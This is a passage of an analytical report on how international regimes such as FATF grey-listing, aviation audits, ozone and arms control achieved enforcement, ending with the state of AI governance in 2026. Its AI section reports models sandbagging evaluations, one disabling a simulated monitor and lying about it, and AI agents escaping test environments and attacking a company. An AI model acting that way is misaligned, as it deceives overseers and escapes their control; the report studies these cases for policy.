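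Banks enforce FATF's grey list, which itself imposes no sanctions. A bank in a small country needs an account at a large foreign bank to make payments in dollars or euros. The large bank's software gives every country a risk rating, and many banks change that rating only when FATF publishes its list. A worse rating can bring extra checks on each payment, lower credit limits or the closure of the account.

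### What a listing costs

A country on the grey list often has weak institutions or an economic crisis, so investors might have left even without the listing. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from the effects of these other problems. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, mostly emerging economies, 28 of which FATF had listed.

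They had 2,842 variables that might affect investment, including interest rates, credit ratings and many combinations of these. To choose among them they used the lasso, a statistical method that looks for the coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

average squared error + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute values

The second term penalizes complexity, and λ sets its weight. The penalty pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, which removes those variables. Kida and Paetzold ran the lasso once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing and every variable that either search had kept. The second search matters because a variable that makes grey-listing more likely could otherwise distort the result.

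Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around the time of a country's listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 percent of quarterly GDP.

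That seems high for a public warning, since it is about the size of a typical quarterly fall in countries caught in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The estimate covers the three quarters before and after each listing, and it drops to 4.8 percent with only one quarter on either side. Grey-listing also accounts for only 0.7 percent of the observations. One earlier study found little effect on 38 tax havens, while another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad.

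Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, studied 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point. They estimated the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the example above. They also tested for a sudden change at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. Their lower estimate is easier to believe, and still a heavy cost for a poor country.

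### Do better grades mean safer flights or less crime?

ICAO calculates that far fewer fatal accidents have occurred since 1999 than would have occurred at the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. This is weak evidence that the audits reduced accidents, because accident rates had been falling for decades before the audits began, and ICAO partly credits better technology and other safety measures.

Testing the scores country by country is difficult because crashes are rare. If there is one fatal accident per five million flights, a country whose airlines make 100,000 flights a year can expect one every 50 years. A single crash can also dominate the figures. Deaths in commercial aviation rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to AVweb's *Global Aviation Safety Sees Mixed Trends In 2024, ICAO Reports*. South Korea had one of the highest audit scores in the world, but 179 of the 2024 deaths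 occurred when a South Korean airliner landed without its wheels down and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway.

The scores partly support the complaint that governments learn to tick boxes. Between 2014 and 2024, scores for the first five elements, which cover laws, staff and manuals, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the last three, which cover how inspectors use them, rose by 3.7. In West and Central Africa, the average for aviation law reached 83 percent, above the world average, but the average for resolving safety problems was 36 percent. Some lag is natural because a country needs a law before it can enforce one. But 39 of 89 repeat audits produced a lower score than the previous audit, which suggests that many improvements do not last.

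Money laundering is even harder to measure. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized less than 1 percent of criminal proceeds. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results concern money flows and do not show that listing reduces laundering. Some of the missing payments may have moved to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies, where the police see less.

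Countries in good standing with FATF have still let in dirty money. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's largest bank, and FATF grey-listed neither Estonia nor Denmark. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a more direct test by posing as consultants and emailing thousands of firms around the world that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner could stay hidden. Firms in tax havens, which had been under FATF pressure for years, were more likely to insist on proper identification than firms in rich countries, including the United States. So pressure can change what firms do, but FATF had applied it unevenly.

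### Who writes the rules

FATF has 40 members, 38 of them countries, and most of those are rich or large. None of the 19 countries and territories on its grey list in February 2021 was a member. Two members, Turkey and South Africa, were added later, so membership doesn't guarantee protection. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. They cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap such countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A finance ministry with only a few specialists may assign them to satisfying evaluators when theft by officials is the bigger problem.

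FATF partly conceded the point in October 2024. It decided that it would normally review the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk, and would give those it reviews two years to improve.

ICAO is formally fairer, since every member has a vote in its assembly. Poor countries can also pool their inspectors in a regional organisation, though each government remains responsible for the result. But poor countries have no vote on the American ratings or the European list, which cause most of the harm.

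### Who can afford to ignore a listing

Mexico repaired its oversight because its airlines needed the United States, their largest foreign market. Russia had no such reason. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western companies cancelled their leases on hundreds of aircraft in Russia, but Russia kept the planes and put them on its own register. ICAO declared a significant safety concern that June. By then the EU, the United States and others had closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so the airlines had few Western routes left to lose, and the concern was still unresolved at the end of 2024. Iran and North Korea, which sanctions had already cut off from most international banking, have likewise spent years on FATF's blacklist.

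A country that controls the market is just as hard to influence. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. FATF has never grey-listed the United States, and a foreign bank that wanted to treat the country as high-risk would still need dollars.

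## What the historical cases have in common

The dates for the eight regimes show that governments only loosely followed the order suggested by the seven steps from scientific assessment to enforcement.

| Regime | First expert warning | First binding rule in force | First outside checks | First tested enforcement | Years from warning to rule, then from rule to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
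| Ozone | 1974 | 1989 | No inspectors; air measurements exposed illegal production in 2018 | 1995, Russia | 15, then 6 |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1945 | 1970 | Early 1960s, at single plants | 1991, Iraq | 25, then 21 |
| Nuclear tests | 1955 | 1963 | 1963, governments' own instruments; shared network from the late 1990s | None | 8 |
| Biological weapons | 1924 | 1928 (use); 1975 (possession) | None | 2022, a Russian complaint that failed | 4 or 51, then 47 |
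| Chemical weapons | 1924 | 1928 (use); 1997 (possession) | 1997 | 2021, Syria | 4 or 73, then 24 |
| Climate | 1965 | 1994 (reporting); 2005 (limits) | Mid-1990s, reviews of reports | 2008, Greece | 29 or 40, then 3 |
| Aviation | None before the rule | 1947 | 1992, United States; 1999, ICAO | Mid-1990s, American limits on routes | Rule to enforcement: almost 50 |
| Money laundering | No single warning | None | Early 1990s, visits by other members | 2000, first blacklist | No binding rule |

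Some of these dates are debatable. President Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, but Svante Arrhenius had calculated its warming effect in 1896. A League of Nations commission reported on gas and germ warfare in 1924, after armies had used gas on a large scale.

### The order governments followed

Outside checks are the step that most often happens out of order. Nuclear inspectors visited individual plants years before the NPT required most states to admit them, and the network that monitors for nuclear tests has run for decades although the test-ban treaty is not in force. Aviation had binding standards for 45 years before anyone systematically checked how governments applied them. The anti-money-laundering regime was set up without a treaty.

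The time it took to agree on binding rules was only weakly related to the strength of the evidence. Governments banned most nuclear tests eight years after the United Nations took up the issue of fallout, while scientists were still arguing about the effects of low doses of radiation. Binding limits on greenhouse gases took forty years.

Most of the states that first faced enforcement were in no position to refuse. Iraq had lost a war, Russia in 1995 needed foreign money to close its CFC factories, and Greece wanted to keep trading emissions permits. None of these regimes has used a formal penalty to force a leading power to change its behavior. The closest case is China's crackdown on illegal CFC-11, which came after measurements were published but without any finding against the country.

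### Experts as persuaders

The best-known account of how experts influence governments is *Introduction* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas called networks of such experts epistemic communities. Their members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy project. A lobby may also share values and a policy project, but it has no shared tests that could prove it wrong.

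In Haas's account, ministers who face an unfamiliar danger often don't know where their country's interest lies, so they ask experts, who explain the danger's causes and suggest policies. Some of these experts gain posts in ministries and treaty secretariats, where their views can persist after the initial alarm has passed. If one network of experts advises several governments, those governments may come to see their interests the same way.

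Ozone is the standard example. Haas's case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with gathering the evidence, taking it to governments and manufacturers, and helping both form their policies. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) makes a similar claim about the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories about how one might start.

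The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, rejects the idea that science drove the ozone treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel, perhaps the most important assessment of long-term depletion, reported the year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. He gives more weight to the American ban on spray cans, which led American producers to complain that European rivals had an unfair advantage. From 1986 the American firms reconsidered their opposition to controls, while European firms kept resisting and cited scientific uncertainty, although both had the same science. Climate also fits Haas's account poorly, since researchers have studied it for longer and measured it more thoroughly than ozone depletion, yet far fewer binding rules have followed.

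Haas wrote that experts' influence on states still depends heavily on the distribution of power. One study in his collection found that economists' agreement mattered only on questions far from the political dispute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research looked at single cases, usually involving scientists, which makes it hard to tell how often expert networks fail.

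The work of experts seems to explain what the rules contain better than it explains why governments accepted them. Specialists worked out the ozone-depletion weights for chemicals and the monitoring network for the test ban, which diplomats could hardly have done alone. But the VEREX group on biological weapons was just as expert, and governments never adopted the protocol they negotiated after its work on 21 verification measures.

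### Shocks

Hiroshima is the clearest case of a shock making people consider ambitious international rules. Zaidi and Dafoe, as Hatz summarises them, found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, including giving up the American monopoly on the bomb. Grundmann makes a similar point about the ozone hole. Before it, people pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin. The hole was sudden and unpredicted, whereas scientists had predicted the floods and droughts that people associate with climate change.

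Yet the shock of 1945 produced no general treaty on nuclear weapons for 25 years, and the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk did not lead any government to use the biological weapons treaty. Disasters are also common enough that a new rule will usually come shortly after one.

Shocks led to change fastest where an authority already had the power to act. The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators two years after the Colombian airliner crashed near New York, and the European Union published its list of banned airlines two years after the Red Sea crash. The discovery of Iraq's bomb programme led within six years to stronger nuclear inspections by an agency that had existed since 1957. In 1946, by contrast, governments had to design a nuclear agency and agree to obey it at the same time.

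### What a rule costs the leading states

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American decisions, driven by a comparison of domestic costs and benefits, largely determined the fate of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, whereas, according to some of the most influential analyses, Kyoto would have left the country worse off overall even if every party complied.

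Economists usually see such treaties as a way to stop free-riding, but neither protocol fitted that description for the United States. Sunstein thinks a better-designed climate agreement, such as one that included developing countries, could still benefit the world.

The other regimes offer some support. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the chemical weapons treaty because they stood to lose exports without it, and France and China signed the test ban only after finishing their tests.

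But whether a treaty looks cheap depends on who estimates its costs and benefits. Most of the benefits of saving the ozone layer lay decades ahead, and Sunstein notes that American analysts discounted future benefits at a fairly low rate. A higher rate would have made the Montreal Protocol look less attractive. Some studies under President Clinton also found that the Kyoto Protocol would cost little, but even officials in his administration doubted them. And the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice in ten years, although its real stake in the climate can't have changed that fast.

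What a treaty would cost the leading states is still the best guide to whether they joined it, but is less useful for predicting when. Experts produced many of the cost estimates, so this explanation is hard to separate from Haas's.

### Whether inspection can replace trust

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the risk of cheating, which governments often give as the reason they cannot limit weapons, is an incomplete explanation. A state could always let others monitor it. With enough monitoring, the other states would catch cheating at once and could respond, so no state would need to trust another.

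Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for delay, an agreement holds without inspectors only if

(chance that arming works + chance it doesn't × chance of being caught) × value of the agreement ≥ chance that arming works × gain from being armed − cost of arming

Suppose the agreement is worth 20, arming works 20 percent of the time and brings a gain of 40, and each attempt reduces the payoff by 2. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6. If spies and satellites detect 5 percent of failed attempts, the expected loss from cheating is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) × 20 = 4.8, which is less than the gain, so the agreement collapses. If monitoring detected 50 percent, the loss would be 12 and the agreement could hold.

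But inspectors who can find a hidden weapon can also learn which targets to attack. If that information gives the inspecting state an advantage worth 25, more than the whole agreement is worth, that state would do better to collect the information and then break the agreement. The other state expects this, so it refuses inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. In the Cold War, most agreements, such as the 1963 test ban, covered weapons each side could monitor alone.

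The chemical industry's trial inspections show that governments can sometimes ease the conflict between openness and secrecy by working out what an inspector must see and hiding the rest. Good monitoring is not enough by itself, as the long wait for a full test ban showed. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition mainly as a result of the conflict between openness and secrecy, but in a later book Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. That fits the Soviet Union's decision in 1987 to accept chemical inspections it had long resisted.

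### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues tried to measure how well treaties work in general. They published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes searching 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect.

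Across the six fields studied, only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, while one of the largest improvements in child labour came with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

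The researchers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: information sharing, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They concluded that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That advice rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties and two of the five environmental ones included enforcement, but none of the other 28 did. The finding outside trade and finance therefore comes from only two treaties. Enforcement provisions may also go unused, as when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before the penalty could apply.

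Reciprocity may be another reason trade treaties succeed. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each one loses if another breaks its commitments and has a reason to bring a case. But a government that mistreats its own citizens causes its treaty partners no direct loss. If reciprocity makes governments willing both to write penalties into a treaty and to comply with it, adding penalties to a human rights treaty may change little.

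The researchers made different outcomes comparable by converting them into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 has a Z-statistic of 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 has a Z-statistic of only 2. A high Z-statistic can therefore reflect a precise estimate of a small benefit. Averaging Z-statistics across child labour and air pollution gives a rough idea of whether treaties have any effect, but is a poor way to measure its size.

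Such studies also cannot easily separate a treaty's effect from the kind of government that joins it. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that the apparent effect of one monetary treaty came largely from which states chose to join. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* replies that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them, and finds a substantial effect after matching similar countries. Hoffman's team found larger effects at signing than at ratification, and none when a treaty entered into force. They take this to suggest that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour. It could equally mean that governments sign after they have already changed their behaviour.

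The study's plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, specified the comparisons by field and by enforcement in advance, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look useless because nobody has studied them rigorously. Security treaties are especially hard to study because there is no data on bombs that countries never built. The study gives good reason to doubt that signing a treaty achieves much by itself, but it cannot show whether nuclear safeguards or the ozone limits worked.

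### Treaties that never formed

The table includes only regimes that produced at least some working rules, so it cannot show whether a feature they share, such as a scientific panel, is the reason those rules exist. Failed efforts may have had panels too.

The talks on plastic pollution have had no such success. In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty by the end of 2024. Sessions in Busan in December 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 both ended without one, and a one-day session in February 2026 dealt with electing officers. Around a hundred countries wanted the treaty to address plastic production, while oil and petrochemical producers wanted it to deal mainly with waste. Scientists had documented the pollution thoroughly, but the dispute was over a limit on production that would have cost several powerful producers a great deal, as Sunstein's account would predict.

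*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) avoids the problem for weapons by studying 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, whether or not anyone agreed to limit them. It examines how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use each technology.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the military and economy |
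|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: agreements with several ways of checking | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of the country's industry, whereas an inspector who could properly check cyber weapons would see far more. Vaynman and Volpe's comparison includes failures, so it is better evidence than another study of a famous success. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

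### Carrying the cases over to AI

People who compare AI with nuclear technology point to the possible scale of the harm, the mix of civil and military uses, and the rivalry between great powers. Their best argument is that AI also depends on physical inputs. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments might control advanced chips somewhat as they control uranium and plutonium, because the chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than past nuclear verification if negotiators focus on such hardware and develop the methods early.

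Critics reply that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Unlike nuclear material, a trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, so controls on chips cannot undo its release. Private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. AI also has uses almost everywhere, which would put it with cyber weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. A large data centre might be easier to inspect than software in general, but inspectors could still come across the work of thousands of customers there.

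Climate change offers a comparison for AI, which is useful to nearly everyone but poses a danger whose size experts still dispute. Both create a temptation to free-ride. Grundmann calls climate change a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no agreed test of success, and ozone depletion a "tame" one, because everyone could recognise a return to the old level of chlorine. AI looks wicked in this sense because governments have not agreed on how safe it needs to be.

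But far fewer firms train the most capable AI models than burn fossil fuels. In this respect AI more closely resembles the ozone case, where, as Grundmann notes, five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air very precisely, but there is no comparable measure of the danger from AI. Developers can also release and replace several generations of AI models during a single IPCC assessment.

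Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where it fits badly. She argues that it supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals thinkable and shows governments what not to copy, and that differences between two technologies can be instructive. This fairly describes how scholars use history, but if differences also count as useful, no mismatch can count against the analogy. Her review records other cautions: nobody can test what different terms would have achieved in 1946, and the most relevant nuclear precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

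Narrower comparisons are easier to test. Historians can only speculate about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted the Baruch Plan if its steps had come in a different order. But engineers can run trials to see whether inspectors can check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets, much as chemical companies did in their plants from 1988.

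## Scientific agreement and binding rules on AI today

As of December 2026, AI is the subject of international scientific assessments, voluntary promises, domestic laws and a treaty. Nearly all the binding rules are domestic, and no treaty lets anyone inspect an AI developer in another country.

| Step | Where AI stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Two international reports in 2026, one of them from a UN panel |
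| Shared standards | Agreed research priorities; no agreed measure of danger |
| Political commitment | Talks in Geneva and between the United States and China; a voluntary accord between companies and the White House |
| Binding treaty | One framework convention, with no limits on AI models |
| Reporting | Duties on companies in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
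| Audit or inspection | Voluntary audits about to begin; compulsory ones in Illinois from 2028 |
| Enforcement | Fines under domestic law; no penalties between states |

### Who wrote the assessments

Governments at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular scientific report on AI safety. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the final text. The report's list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also commented.

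Singapore's government brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on what AI safety research is most needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei who spoke for themselves rather than their companies. The 2025 version covered three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems already in use. The 2026 version added a fourth, preparing society for accidents and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

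The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The UN selected its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). They serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Two members are from the United States and two from China, although the American government voted against appointing the panel. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July.

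Bengio therefore chairs one of these bodies, co-chairs another and sits on the steering committee of the third. Several other researchers worked on more than one, and the UN report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it makes agreement among the three documents weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on its size

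Both assessment reports find that AI is improving quickly and that methods for testing and controlling it are falling behind. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. It also reports that the best score on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year.

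The reports also agree that safety tests are becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise them as tests. In reasoning reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model wrote during one evaluation that the task might be a test, and that deliberately poor answers might help it be deployed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it to succeed "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done.

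Experts disagree much more about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would have to hold at once. The systems would have to be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use that ability against people's wishes, either because someone instructed them to or because training gave them the wrong goals. Finally, people would have to put them where they could do great harm, for example by giving them access to power grids or cloud computing.

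Some researchers consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. When the first edition came out, Newsday reported that one of the biggest disputes among AI researchers was over when AI would surpass people at a wide variety of tasks. The second edition sets out four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

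The February report, which used research published before December 2025, concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because they could not yet operate on their own for long. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help) from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and cooperating beforehand, and that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into companies from supposedly secure test environments. People could still shut these systems down, so the attacks were not a loss of control as the February report defines it, but some of the evidence now comes from real attacks rather than laboratory tests.

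There is much wider agreement on what to study, as there was in the UN's 1955 debate on fallout. The Singapore Consensus calls for tests that still work when a model can recognise them, ways to make openly released models harder to misuse, and checks on the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. It says that agreeing on such priorities puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, which helps explain why rival companies could sign up to them.

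In the same document, Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They therefore call for stronger incentives and accountability alongside new research. They do not say which laws should provide these, and describe their work as "not a policy document". The two assessment reports also avoid recommending particular policies.

### Evidence that may come too late

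The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but if they wait for conclusive proof, they may miss the chance to prevent the harm. Bengio and colleagues use the same term but put more weight on the risk that governments act too early and lock in rules that don't work.

The United Nations panel gives several reasons why the evidence lags behind. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, design most of the safety tests, and largely choose which results to show governments. The answers to a test may have been in a model's training data. Many older tests are now too easy to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Models that can deceive evaluators make these problems worse. Testing an agent properly also requires building a realistic environment for it to act in, which costs far more than writing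 a set of questions.

Governments also acted on CFCs before they had proof of harm, but chemists could calculate a likely loss of ozone, and governments could tighten the limits later. AI researchers have no equation for calculating the probability of disaster from a model's test scores, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

Developers have tried to avoid the dilemma with "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add safeguards or hold back a model if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. This lets people who disagree about how likely a danger is agree on what to do if it appears. The commitments work only if the test can detect the ability, and a model that recognises the test may hide the ability.

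Some measures are worth taking whether the danger turns out to be large or small. If companies report serious incidents and let independent testers examine their models, governments will have better evidence for later decisions. The UN panel considers the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable", and says incident reporting and monitoring after release can help reduce it.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further than the panel did. At the launch he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The report supports his call to act more than his claim about knowledge. The panel lists much that scientists do not know, including how much AI helps people without state backing to make biological weapons, and whether existing rules on AI achieve anything. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable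 AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a reason for caution, but it is not an estimate of how likely such harm is.

### The argument over the UN panel's independence

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel when they negotiated its mandate. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

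The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve its summary line by line as they do the IPCC's. The panel could therefore publish four months after its first meeting, while an IPCC assessment takes at least five years. But no government has committed itself to the findings, so a negotiator who dislikes them can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 people.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. A General Assembly resolution limits both the panel and the UN's new dialogue on AI to civilian uses, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or military use of models that civilians also use.

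Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The founding resolution left the panel's working methods vague. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments meet together to set such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The AI panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports, with less scientific review.

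*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties make the panel's findings easier to attack, even though they do not show that anyone altered a finding. The US Atomic Energy Commission's assurances about fallout lost credibility in a similar way, because the commission also built the bombs. But excluding everyone with industry links would shut out many of the people who understand the most capable models, because they work for companies.

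The report defines AI systems broadly as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that laws based on the report could repeat the omission. The criticism of the definition is fair, but "erases" is too strong, because the report elsewhere attributes many harms to developers' design choices and notes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

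### The promises of 2026

Governments discussed the panel's report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The panel's next annual report will go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page. Heads of AI companies came to the UN in September, but they can make commitments only for their companies, not for states.

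The talks between the United States and China may matter more, because companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading models. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. After a summit in September, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

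Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. A treaty under the Vienna Convention has to be in writing, so what was said in Shenzhen is at most a political commitment. A channel for communicating about incidents could still be useful, because without one each government might mistake an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control for a deliberate attack.

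In the United States, the most specific promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

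The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have the standards. That is unlikely to matter if the auditors spend January preparing. But an audit only compares a company with a standard, so its value will depend on what the January document requires. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which gives auditors who want to keep their clients a reason to be lenient.

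Outsiders may not be able to judge how strict the US government's tests are. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it. Keeping some tests secret is sensible, since a published list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. But if the pass mark is also secret, other governments cannot tell what an American approval means.

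### A treaty without inspectors

The first binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States, which signed under President Biden. China has not signed.

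The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to complain. These duties apply in full to public authorities, but each party may choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Parties must report to one another on what they have done, but nobody inspects them, and the treaty sets no limit on training or releasing a model.

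The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This requirement is much easier to meet than the test ban treaty's, which calls for ratification by 44 named states, but the convention had not met it by the end of 2025. Even in force, it would do little about the risks described as most severe in the assessment reports. Stricter protocols could be added to it later, but a protocol on the largest models would need to cover companies and security uses, where the convention gives governments a lot of freedom.

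### What the EU requires of the largest models

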